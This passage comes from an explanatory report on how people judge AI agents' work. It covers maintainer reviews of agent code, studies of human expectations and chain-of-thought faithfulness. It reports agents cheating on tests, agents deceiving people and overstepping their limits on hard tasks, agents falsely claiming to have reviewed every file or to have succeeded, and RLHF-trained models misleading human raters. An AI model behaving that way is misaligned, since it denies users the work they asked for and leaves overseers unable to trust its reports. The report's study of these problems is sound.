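| Formatting and similar errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

In one task, the agent had to write a function that extracts part of a text without cutting an emoji in half. Its function did the same job as the maintainer's, and METR had good reason to think it was correct, based on the project's 26 test cases. But the agent had written too few tests of its own, the documentation and formatting did not meet the project's standards, and the code was longer than it needed to be. METR estimated that a person could fix these problems in 15 minutes.

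METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make one of the agent's changes usable, or 26 minutes if the change had passed the tests. These are rough guesses by people who did not maintain the projects. If they are about right, the agent's work was still useful, since maintainers starting from scratch had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task.

Four passing changes are too few to show how often a passing change is usable. If half of all such changes were usable, there would be only a 6% chance that a sample of four contained none. If a quarter were usable, the chance would be 32%, so the result is compatible with that rate. The two projects also have hundreds of contributors and strict standards. Someone writing a small program for their own use might have been happy with the emoji function as it was.

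### What maintainers accepted

In March, METR (2026) published a larger study based on SWE-bench Verified. Four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes written by five models, covering 95 problems. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

The maintainers either accepted each change or asked for revisions, as they would in their normal work. To reduce bias, METR did not tell them where a change came from and mixed in 47 changes written by people. It also put different solutions to the same problem in separate batches, and found no sign that having seen a problem before made the maintainers harsher or more lenient. The maintainers could still have guessed the source of some changes, because AI-written code often has a recognisable style and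 the human-written changes were already part of the projects.

The maintainers rejected 32% of the 47 human-written changes, even though the projects had already accepted all of them. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that a change is useless. On average, the maintainers rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over details that maintainers disagree about.

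METR allowed for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the rate for human-written changes. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the agents' changes that had passed the tests. Without the adjustment, they rejected between half and two thirds of those changes, compared with 32% of human-written ones.

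Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the project, even though they passed the tests. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers rejected many of its additional passing changes for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.

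The maintainers' verdicts also change a model's time horizon, a common measure of capability. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when the tests decided what counted as success, and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. METR warns that the exact figures are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, but it is confident that the tests overstate the time horizon by a lot.

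Reviewers accepted none of the changes in the first study and about half of the passing ones in the second. Differences between the studies may help explain this. The tasks in the first were much larger, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the second. In the second study, METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which had been a fault in 14 of the 15 changes in the first. Most of the models in the second study were also newer.

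Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that tests written for one particular fix may fail a different fix that works just as well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of those problems, though these were not a random selection. In a separate analysis, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommends a different benchmark because SWE-bench Verified is "increasingly contaminated", meaning that its problems and solutions are in models' training data. Contamination is unlikely to explain the maintainers' rejections, since a model that had memorised the accepted fix should have found it easier to satisfy the maintainers.

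### No chance to revise

In both studies the agent submitted its work once and got no feedback. Human contributors to these projects normally get comments and revise their code, and the 47 human-written changes were final versions that the projects had already accepted. Neither study included people's first drafts, which might also have done badly. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems.

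The faults in the first study support this reply, since a reviewer could address many of them in a sentence, for example by pointing out missing documentation. Feedback also worked during the Bun rewrite, where the agents gave up their workarounds within hours of Sumner's objection.

But someone has to notice a fault before they can give feedback on it. A maintainer can find one by reading the code, while the clinic's owner would learn of a fault in the booking system only when two patients arrived for the same appointment. The share of changes that are acceptable at the first attempt therefore probably understates what an agent can do for an expert, but it is a reasonable guide to what someone without expertise would get. METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished change, which would include the time spent on feedback.

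The newest model in either study is from September 2025, and maintainers might well accept more of the code that today's models write. In November 2026 METR updated its measurements of time horizons and added tasks that call for judgement. In one of them, which only people can score, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff did not find any of the designs clearly useful. Designing an evaluation is very different from fixing a bug, so this result is weak evidence of whether maintainers would accept the same models' code. But it suggests that the gap between work a computer can check and work that needs an expert's judgement has persisted beyond the models of 2025.

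### Passing by cheating

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. The final score may not reveal the cheating, so testers have to examine what the agent did during the run. In the study of 18 tasks, METR checked the records and excluded several runs in which the agent had come across the maintainer's own solution online.

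Agents also cheated in some apparently successful runs on tasks that take people hours, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to complete it. Long tasks impress observers most, but an apparent success on them needs extra checking.

Cheating can make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. The test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

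| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but did not consider any of these figures reliable. Counting a cheated run as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which a cheated run does not establish. Excluding cheated runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

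How to score cheating depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to use the agent should count cheating as failure, since the agent didn't deliver the work. But this could understate the most the model can do. Measuring that would require running the task again with the loophole closed, or with clearer instructions, since METR believes that a task's wording also affects how often models cheat.

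### Agents' reports of their own work

People who can neither test nor review an agent's work may have to rely on the agent's own account of it. In *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, Binksmith describes a week in which the AI Village, a project where AI agents share a group chat and pursue a common goal, gave seven agents a computer each and asked them to complete as many games as possible. None of them won a game, but Claude Opus 4.1 reported winning Mahjong Solitaire, in which the player clears the board by matching pairs of tiles, without having matched any. Claude Opus 4 announced a victory at Minesweeper after flagging four of the ten mines.

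These 2025 models had trouble seeing the screen, and Binksmith finds it very hard to tell whether they misread it or misrepresented what had happened. Not all of their mistakes made them look more successful. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly clicked in the wrong place, concluded that the game was broken and gave up, so an observer who believed its reports would have blamed the games.

Newer models also give unreliable accounts of simpler work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running 12 recent models to review sets of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. All the files would have fitted into each model's working memory. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent, then compared this record with the agent's own account of its work.

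In 774 of the 1,140 runs, or 68%, the agent missed at least one file entirely. It disclosed this in only 152 of those runs. In 409 it claimed to have reviewed everything, and in the other 213 it didn't mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file. Agents that disclosed an incomplete review missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that someone still had to review the rest.

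These rates probably don't apply to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues used only five review tasks and deliberately made them laborious, because simpler tasks did not reliably produce false claims.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use instead, comparing 435 reports from real conversations between programmers and coding agents with the records of the work. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. This standard is strict, because even a long report fails it if one claim is unsupported, whether or not that claim is true. In a separate collection of claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, the most common fault by far was overstating success. In one case, an agent said it had fixed a database that was missing its tables. It had changed the code,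 but the new code discarded every instruction for creating a table, and the user discovered this only by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

An agent's reports of success are more reliable evidence if it seldom reports success after failing. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested agents on websites altered to make the tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task complete in at least 99% of their runs, but between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. An agent that declares success almost every time does so about as often after a failure as after a success, so its declaration is little evidence that it succeeded.

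Such a report may be an honest mistake. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked to return an item to an online shop, and the altered site falsely confirmed the return. The agent accepted the confirmation and stopped without checking the order's status. A person might easily have done the same, but the return had not gone through.

### From good work to other work

Expert review is the best of these methods for judging the quality of a particular piece of work. A reviewer can find faults that nobody wrote a test for, explain why they matter and estimate how long they would take to fix. Reviews of many pieces of work can also show how often an agent's work is good enough, as METR's reviews did for small fixes to three established projects.

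Neither automatic scores nor expert review of an agent's work on one kind of task shows that its ability transfers to another. Even if the maintainers of pytest accepted every change an agent offered, the agent might still design a poor booking system for a clinic. Someone fixing a bug in pytest starts with a description of the problem and a large body of code in which other people have already made most of the design decisions. For the booking system, the agent would have to make those decisions itself.

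Experts can find good reasons in the code for their opinions about transfer, as Lattner did for his doubts about the C compiler. But he could not tell from the code alone how large the problem would be, and measuring it required tests on randomly generated programs.

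## Experiments on how people judge AI ability

Since 2023, several research groups have tested Brooks's claim that people judge an AI system as they would judge a person. They asked people to predict how an AI would do on particular questions, often after showing them some of its other answers. The researchers knew how the AI had done, so they could measure how far off the predictions were and whether they were too high or too low.

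### Judging an AI by what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) started from a simple account of how people judge one another, which they call the ability model. In this model, each person has a single level of ability in a subject, and each problem has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. An observer infers someone's ability from their successes and failures, then uses it to predict how they will do on other problems.

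In this model, some results reveal more than others. Suppose a strong student solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 10%. (These figures are invented.)

| Result | Strong student | Weak student | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 80% | Almost nothing |
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 10% | Six times likelier from the strong student |
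| Fails an easy problem | 2% | 20% | Ten times likelier from the weak student |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 90% | About twice as likely from the weak student |

Success on a hard task is therefore good evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task is good evidence of low ability. The paper's formal condition for failures implies the opposite, apparently by mistake, but both statements hold under the logistic formula commonly used to score school tests.

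To apply the model to an AI, the observer also has to know which problems are hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people fill this gap with what they know about human difficulty:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

If λ is 0, the observer correctly judges how hard tasks are for the AI. If λ is 1, the observer assumes that whatever is hard for people is just as hard for the AI. The paper defines human projection as the ability model combined with a λ above 0.

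To test this, they collected 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from an international school test, most written for fourth or eighth grade. They measured each problem's difficulty for people by the share of adults, recruited online, who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave each problem once to ChatGPT 3.5, which solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including those that nearly everyone solved. Knowing how hard a problem was for people was practically no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would solve it.

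Participants still relied on how hard the problems are for people. On average, the 911 people who predicted ChatGPT's results gave it an 80% chance of solving a problem, which was almost exactly right. But they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, expecting it to solve about 90% of the easiest and only 65% of the hardest.

Next, each participant estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a particular hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and revised the estimate. As the ability model predicts, a success on that other problem raised estimates more when it was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more when it was easy. The statistical fit implies that a success on one of the hardest problems raised estimates by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points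 more than a failure on a hard one.

The figure for failures may understate the habit. Participants were predicting performance on a hard problem, so some may have discounted a failure on an easy problem because it looked so different. A success on another hard problem may also have seemed more relevant than it was because the two problems looked alike.

People who complained about Anthropic's C compiler over "hello world" were reacting to a failure on an easy task. Someone impressed by success on a hard task makes the same kind of inference in the opposite direction. Dreyfuss and Raux do not call this habit irrational. Most users don't know what an AI learned from, and assuming that it resembles a person gives them a starting point.

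### Two kinds of useless answer

Mathematics problems have clear answers and little emotional weight, so Dreyfuss and Raux ran a second test with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of human-checked answers. When it fails, it usually gives good advice about something the parent did not ask about.

Some of these misunderstandings are more reasonable than others. If a user asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could plausibly make the first mistake. The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges. In each pair, the users asked the same question and got answers that other parents rated equally useless, but one misunderstanding seemed much more reasonable than the other.

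They then showed 905 parents and expecting parents three good answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones. Half the participants saw reasonable misunderstandings and half saw unreasonable ones. The unreasonable misunderstandings reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more and their trust in it by 75% more. When participants chose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen reasonable misunderstandings chose Dewey, compared with 39% of the others.

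Both groups judged the same chatbot, so this difference came from the kind of mistake they had seen, not from how often Dewey was right. The effect on later behaviour is less certain because few people used Dewey afterwards. Within three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) had asked it a question.

A clinic owner could make this mistake with an agent's booking system. Greeting patients in the wrong language looks absurd but may take a minute to fix, while occasionally losing a cancellation looks more like ordinary human error but may do much more harm.

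### Deciding which tasks to hand over

Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that full projection leads people to make all-or-nothing decisions about what to use an AI for. If an AI does better than people at one of two kinds of task, a user who believes in a single scale of ability concludes that it must be better at the other too. If it does worse at one, the user gives up on it for both. A user who never tries the AI also gets no evidence that could correct a low opinion, so unjustified rejection can last indefinitely.

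They tested this with two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, and the AI solved 66% of each. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and after each decision they saw whether their choice had succeeded. Then they made a final choice for ten problems of each type. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

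Half the participants worked with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others worked with the same AI described as a "black box". In the final choice, 34% of the Morgan group gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% of the black box group. More people chose the best policy in the black box group (73%) than in the Morgan group (55%).

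These percentages come from just 59 and 58 people. An earlier round with 309 participants also found less over-adoption of the black box, but did not find more people choosing the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants misjudged which set was harder for people, and labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" in the second round. That explanation is reasonable, but the finding that a plainer presentation improves decisions depends on the smaller round.

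The mistake also had a fairly small effect on scores. A participant could expect 14.4 correct answers out of 20 under the best policy, 13.2 by giving everything to the AI, and only 10.1 by giving everything to people. In this experiment, someone who rejected the AI because it had failed some easy problems would have lost much more than someone who trusted it with everything.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same decision across many more subjects. They define a "human generalization function", which relates what people have seen a model do to what they expect of it elsewhere. The function takes a question, the model's answer and a second question, and returns the probability people would assign to the model answering the second question correctly.

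An ordinary benchmark measures a model *f* on a fixed set of questions:

Σ *p*(*x*) · *t*(*x*, *f*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of the test made up of question *x*, and *t*(*x*, *f*) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. In use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think of the model. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace the fixed share with *h*(*x* | *f*), the share of question *x* among those that people decide to give this particular model:

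Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*)

On this second measure, a better model can score worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. A user who tries the first model sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, so it is always right. A user who tries the second sees it handle advanced calculus and gives it questions in all three subjects. If the subjects come up equally often, a third of its answers are wrong.

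Whether the second user is worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does. That user also gets twice as many correct answers as the first, so they are better off if wrong answers are easy to spot and discard. If the answers are doses of medicine, the first model is safer.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements to study how people generalise, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to prompt a revision.

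The lack of change matters for Brooks's argument because people do not treat every success as evidence that an AI can do everything. The researchers' statistical model of these judgements predicts that a correct answer about a television comedy would hardly affect people's confidence in the AI's arithmetic. People generalise between subjects that seem related to them, as they would with a person, and misjudge the AI when its abilities aren't related in the same way. Participants who saw the model Llama 2 work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, which it got wrong. Others saw it keep track of soccer players changing positions and became more confident about a nearly identical problem, which it also got wrong.

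In the same statistical model, a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's estimate for another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. A right answer to a simple question about colours did little to raise people's confidence in the AI's ability to answer chemistry questions, but a wrong answer was more likely to lower it.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' results. GPT-4, the most capable model, ranked first when users needed only 50% confidence to rely on a model, scoring 0.569 against the runner-up's 0.528. It ranked last when users needed 99% confidence, as someone might for medical advice. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

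GPT-4's last-place finish is weak evidence that it does worse than the other models on the tasks people choose for it, though the arithmetic example proves that a stronger model can do worse on such tasks. At the 99% level, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and the expectations came from the statistical model, not directly from participants. The score at that level mainly reflects how much people doubt a model on questions it gets wrong, and they would have doubted all eight about equally.

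### Expecting one general ability

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* that people expect an AI's abilities to be more uniform than a person's. If people were projecting human abilities onto the AI, they would expect it to have the same mix of strengths and weaknesses as a person.

Researchers gave 203 online workers 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either another person or an AI. Two thirds of the participants then saw both actual scores. The researchers had matched the AI partners to the human ones so that both kinds were about equally accurate in each subject.

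Without feedback, participants expected an AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more. Feedback made these estimates more accurate, mostly within the first four to six sets, but at the end participants still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues analysed these estimates with item response theory, the family of statistical methods on which the ability model is based. They compared a version that gives each partner one ability with a version that gives each partner a separate ability for each subject. The second fitted better for both people and AIs, so participants noticed that a partner was better at some subjects. But participants expected the four abilities to be much more strongly correlated in an AI than in a person, even while they could see scores that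 showed otherwise.

This made them misread failures as well as successes. Participants with a weak AI partner at first overestimated it overall but underestimated it in mathematics and video games. After the first round of scores, they lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four subjects, even mathematics and video games, where the AI had done better than they expected.

The researchers built each AI partner from separate language models, picking one for each subject to match the human scores, so the partners had a human pattern of strengths by design. Participants were wrong about these partners, but a single real model's abilities might correlate more closely than a person's. Finding out requires statistics on how actual models perform across many tasks.

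### Expecting an AI to choose as people would

Many of an agent's decisions have no correct answer. When Willison asked for a raccoon game and left the design to the agent, it had to decide how hard the game should be. Someone who delegates such decisions needs to predict what the agent will choose as well as what it can do.

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested such predictions with economic choices. In January 2025, 300 people made nine decisions about gambling, waiting for money, sharing it and competing with others. They then predicted GPT-4o's average choices when it acted for a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close.

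In every problem, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people had chosen than to what GPT-4o had chosen. For example, when given 100 tokens to share with a stranger, participants gave away 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give away 32, but it gave away 49. In a game where two players can cooperate or betray each other, participants cooperated 57% of the time and predicted that GPT-4o would cooperate 51% of the time, but it cooperated 10% of the time.

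Participants also projected their own tastes onto GPT-4o. Those who shared more expected it to share more, and those who gambled more expected it to gamble more. Generous participants also predicted more generosity in a sharing problem they had not faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating an earlier answer. In a follow-up, 300 other people predicted what their fellow participants would choose. They projected their own tastes to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate because other people do resemble them.

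He and colleagues show theoretically that a user with these misperceptions can be worse off when an AI improves. Suppose an AI's choices are so far from what people want that even an over-optimistic user avoids it. A new version comes closer, and the user starts delegating decisions to it, although its choices are still worse than the user's own. The experiment did not ask anyone to delegate. GPT-4o also had no information about the individual participants, whereas an agent working for a clinic might have the owner's instructions and past decisions.

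### Wrong answers that look right

In most of these experiments, participants knew whether the AI's answers were correct. Someone judging an agent's program or report often has to work out alone whether it is correct, and the training that makes models pleasant to use may make this harder. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then adjust the first model so that the second gives its answers high scores. If raters miss certain kinds of error, this process can reward answers that contain those errors.

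Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with small models on two tasks, answering questions about long stories and writing short programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Programming students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Training the models raised the rate at which people approved their work by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. The clearest change was that people approved incorrect work more often.

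| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The participants spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain their mistakes. The wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test a participant tried. In one case, the program written after training passed all the participant's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's full set. The program written before training for the same problem passed 58%, but its neat layout made the error easy to find. In the story task, the trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing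 invented quotations.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) report serious problems in the code. During training, the program cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The second model, which did the scoring, was not given the stories. The first model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score only by sounding convincing. When they repeated the training, the resulting model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

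They then reran one of the two versions of the story task with a newer model, complete stories and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. So the original result seems to have depended on the older model as well as on the missing text.

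According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because human judges often have to work with incomplete information. But the original paper does not mention the cuts, and a company training a model would normally try to avoid them. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human judgements or retrain the programming model, though they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. They do not dispute that training a model on people's approval can reward it for misleading them.

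Given this criticism, the story experiment is poor evidence that ordinary training makes models more misleading. It still shows that people approved more wrong answers when the arguments for them were smoother. This finding applies mainly to people in a hurry, because the judges had only three minutes and the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most readers need well over ten minutes to read. The judges therefore had to rely heavily on the arguments.

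### Newer models and finished products

The models in all these experiments are now old. Leading models solve mathematics far beyond a school test, so ChatGPT's strange failures on fourth-grade problems don't show what an agent can do today. If the mathematics experiment were repeated with a leading model, the model would probably solve nearly every problem, and people's main mistake might be to expect too little of it on the hard ones.

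The habits of judgement may last longer. He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting their own tastes, because this doesn't depend on how good the model is. Participants with different tastes made different predictions about the same average choice, so most of them would have been wrong whatever the model chose. Participants who used AI more often did not make better predictions. But a few days' use a week is a rough measure of experience, and Vafa and colleagues point out that people may generalise differently as they get to know these systems. For example, someone who has supervised the same agent for a year may have learned where it fails.

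It is less clear how the findings apply to agents' finished products. Apart from the short programs, participants judged answers to single questions, choices in simple games and brief replies from a chatbot. A playable card game gives a viewer much more to judge. Because most people could not build such a game, it might create a stronger impression of general ability than a solved mathematics problem does. It also gives a careful viewer more chances to find faults, as Jurkovic did in two hours of play.

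An experiment like the one with Dewey could help settle this. Researchers could show two groups of people different versions of a game built by an agent, one with a mistake that human programmers often make and the other with an equally harmful fault that looks absurd. They could then ask each group what else they would trust the agent to build. To find out which group had judged the agent better, they would also have to test it on those other projects.

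## What an agent's written reasoning shows

An agent that builds a card game usually writes about the work too, perhaps in a plan at the start, comments on problems along the way, and an explanation of the design at the end. A sensible plan can impress a viewer as much as the game does, because it looks like a record of how the agent reached the result. Someone who reads that the agent compared three ways of shuffling and chose the fairest may conclude that it understands shuffling and would think just as carefully about a booking system.

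A language model writes one token at a time, computing each from all the text before it, including what it has already written. Any reasoning it writes before an answer is therefore part of the input to that answer. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train models to write such reasoning. The model receives a problem and writes intermediate text followed by an answer, and a program checks the answer. Training then makes the model more likely to write sequences that end in correct answers. Usually nothing checks the intermediate text, so training favours whatever text tends to precede a correct answer, even if it is a poor account of how the model reached it.

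Users often don't see the reasoning an agent writes as it works. OpenAI's o1 hid this reasoning and sometimes showed a tidied summary instead, while DeepSeek-R1 showed all of it. An explanation that an agent writes after finishing can't have influenced the result.

Written reasoning raises the questions of whether the answer depends on the text and whether the text mentions what led to the answer. A model might accurately describe a calculation it could have done without writing anything, or depend heavily on notes that would mislead a reader. Researchers call reasoning "faithful" if it accurately reflects what produced the answer.

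### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test faithfulness by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as an expert's supposed opinion, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the method to models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*.

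Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. An AI judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another.

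These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge applied a looser standard, and that the model may have changed. Classifying the same cases differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. The acknowledgement rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 35.5% for a supposed earlier answer and 79.4% for an answer obtained through unauthorised access.

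The final answers users read are even less complete than the reasoning. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but a short reply could also leave out the hint because the prompt only asked the model to select an answer, not to explain it.

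Reasoning that leaves something out can still be accurate in what it includes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a model that leans towards an answer because of a professor's opinion may still work through real arguments for it. But the reader gets an incomplete account, which is a serious problem if the missing part is the reason the answer is wrong.

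These hints were also very easy to use. A model can use "the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is no strong reason to expect the hint to appear in its reasoning. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested harder hints on mathematics problems that the models could not solve. Some hints took several steps to decipher, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the hint without written reasoning. The reasoning left out both the hint and the steps for working it out in at most three of those runs.

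METR's standard here was looser than Young's, because it accepted reasoning that showed the steps even if the models didn't say that they came from a clue. When METR required the models to mention the clue, they often failed to, even when the clue was complex. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, which may have encouraged them to write about the clues. Still, another model could usually tell from the problem and the reasoning, without seeing the clue, whether a run had used one. It detected 99.3% of the runs that had and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that hadn't.

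### Changing a step to see what follows

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written reasoning by changing that reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer, that answer had not depended on the altered step.

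With Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Within the general-knowledge test, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for a subject called global facts. The model mostly ignored errors in its text on easy questions but followed them more often on hard ones.

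Jia and Mu attribute almost all of this difference to difficulty, but the kind of error also seems to matter. On one set of multistep arithmetic problems, changing a number or an operation led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while verbal errors, such as a false analogy, did so less than 25% of the time. A model is also more likely to fail a hard problem for reasons unrelated to the planted error. However, the continuations that ended in wrong answers reused more of the planted wording than those in which the model ignored the error.

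Even when a model's written reasoning matters to its answer, a reader can't easily tell which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small models solve mathematics problems, then restarted them 50 times from each step to estimate how likely they were to reach the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first remark didn't change the probability, but the second, which led the model to find a sign error in a point's position, raised it from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read only the text were poor at identifying the steps that mattered.

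A step can leave the probability unchanged and still be necessary to the solution, if the model would almost always have written something equivalent next. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that some reasoning is superfluous. Models often settled on an answer well before their reasoning ended, and stopping at that point shortened the text by up to 55% with hardly any loss of accuracy. Double-checking at the end may therefore have had no effect on the answer.

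In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated both questions in one experiment. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which included Albert Einstein more than 99% of the time. Then they inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave Einstein out because it hated humans. The answers clearly depended on the reasoning text, since across 50 such lists the expected name now appeared 26% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 and 8% for each of two Qwen models.

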